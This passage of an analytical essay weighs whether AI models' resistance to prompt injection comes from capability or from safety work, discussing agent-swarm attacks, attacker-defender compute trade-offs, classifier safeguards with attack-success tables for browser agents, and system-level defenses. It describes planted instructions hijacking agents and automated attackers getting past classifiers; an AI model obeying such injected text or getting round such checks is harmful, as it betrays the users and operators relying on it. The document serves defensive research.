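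Extra inference-time compute also helps attackers. In one experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could query the target more times, and it did better when it could learn from each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that every model they tested resisted attacks less well as the attacking model became more capable, and that some highly capable open models resisted them poorly.

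Attackers and defenders may not gain equally. In the test of QwQ-32B, the defender's token use grew far faster than the attacker's work, which favors the attacker. Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage at any given model size, but larger models moved the balance toward the defender. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated best with scores in subjects such as psychology, and less with science and mathematics. If longer thinking improves mathematics more than persuasion, it might help defenders more than attackers, but that is only a guess.

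An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. If an attacker uses 10 million tokens to find one planted instruction that hijacks 10,000 agents, that is 1,000 tokens per agent. The operators, by contrast, use extra tokens for reasoning on every request.

Improving a classifier helps defenders without giving anyone a better tool for writing attacks, whereas a more capable general model can help both sides. Attackers can still use compute to find a way past a classifier, as the automated attacker in Anthropic's October 2026 tests did.

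### Classifiers and the models behind them

Classifiers are easy to test because an operator can switch them on or off without changing the guarded model. Anthropic tested them this way for its Chrome browser agent, using an attacker that combined many known injection techniques.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
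| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards stopped between 5% and 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the improved ones stopped between 80% and 86%. Each row compares old and improved safeguards on the same model, so the model's capability can't explain the change. Sonnet 4.5 was no more robust than its predecessor until Anthropic added safeguards.

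By the definition above, this is a safety property. If anything, classifiers slightly reduce what the whole service can do, because they block some harmless requests.

Capability does affect how good a classifier is, through the model it is built from. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from larger models, and a probe depends on how well the guarded model represents the text. A developer with a better base model may therefore get a better classifier from the same training data. But training can matter more than capability, as when trained Haiku classifiers beat Sonnet. Progress in classifiers is therefore partly a by-product of better models, although adding a classifier to a service is not.

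### Three defensible answers

One argument that the gain from thinking is a by-product of capability is that OpenAI used the same control that improves ordinary performance, without adapting it to attacks. Thinking also worked best where the model had to apply a clear rule, and following instructions is a general ability. It worked poorly on ambiguous requests, where greater ability can't supply the missing rule. But this view doesn't easily explain the cases where greater capability brought no robustness, and it can't explain the large differences between developers.

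Those differences are the best argument for calling robustness a safety property. Attackers succeeded ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5, and a short retraining can remove a model's refusals without removing its abilities. But this evidence is mostly about training and classifiers. At most, it supports the claim that a longer reasoning trace gives the model more opportunity to use what safety training taught it.

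The two views are compatible if thinking mainly increases capability and safety work turns that capability into robustness. This explanation fits the results better than either view alone, although the comparison of trained and untrained versions could still refute it.

A third answer is that robustness is a property of the whole deployed system. The Decoder notes that Opus 5's rate of zero in the July browser test depended on auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Mythos 5's rate was also zero with auto mode on, so a user of that product would have seen no difference between the two models, even though their rates differ eightfold on their own. Dziemian and colleagues also argue for system-level defenses, because the attacks that beat the most robust model in their contest worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time.

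Anthropic found that Opus 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves worse. The company still judged the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm.

This is the right view for a buyer, who uses the product as a whole. It is less useful to a developer deciding what to improve, because a rate of zero for the system doesn't show which part would fail first against a stronger attacker. It also doesn't apply to a customer who uses the same model through the API with different safeguards.

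### Origin and value

Whether a gain is worth having doesn't depend on where it comes from. A hospital is better off if its records agent leaks less often, whatever the reason. Thinking also has a practical advantage over pretraining, as Zaremba and colleagues point out, because an operator can use more of it when the stakes are high.

Whether the gain is a by-product of capability matters for deciding what to research. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety measure rises with capability, more capable models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. They also count it as a success when a new technique ties robustness to capability, because researchers can then move on. Inference-time reasoning would be such a success if it tied the two together reliably, but so far the link is too unreliable. Developers will improve models' reasoning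 for commercial reasons, but clear rules, separation of instructions from data, adversarial training and classifiers still need deliberate work.

A gain in robustness can also come with a larger increase in risk. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew much more that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, with correlations between 81% and 88%. For an agent, the expected loss is

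$$\text{expected loss} = N \, p \, D$$

where N is the number of attacks, p the chance that one succeeds and D the damage it does. Suppose better thinking halves p from 10% to 5%, and the operator responds by letting the agent make payments three times as large. The agent is twice as hard to hijack, but the expected loss has risen by half.
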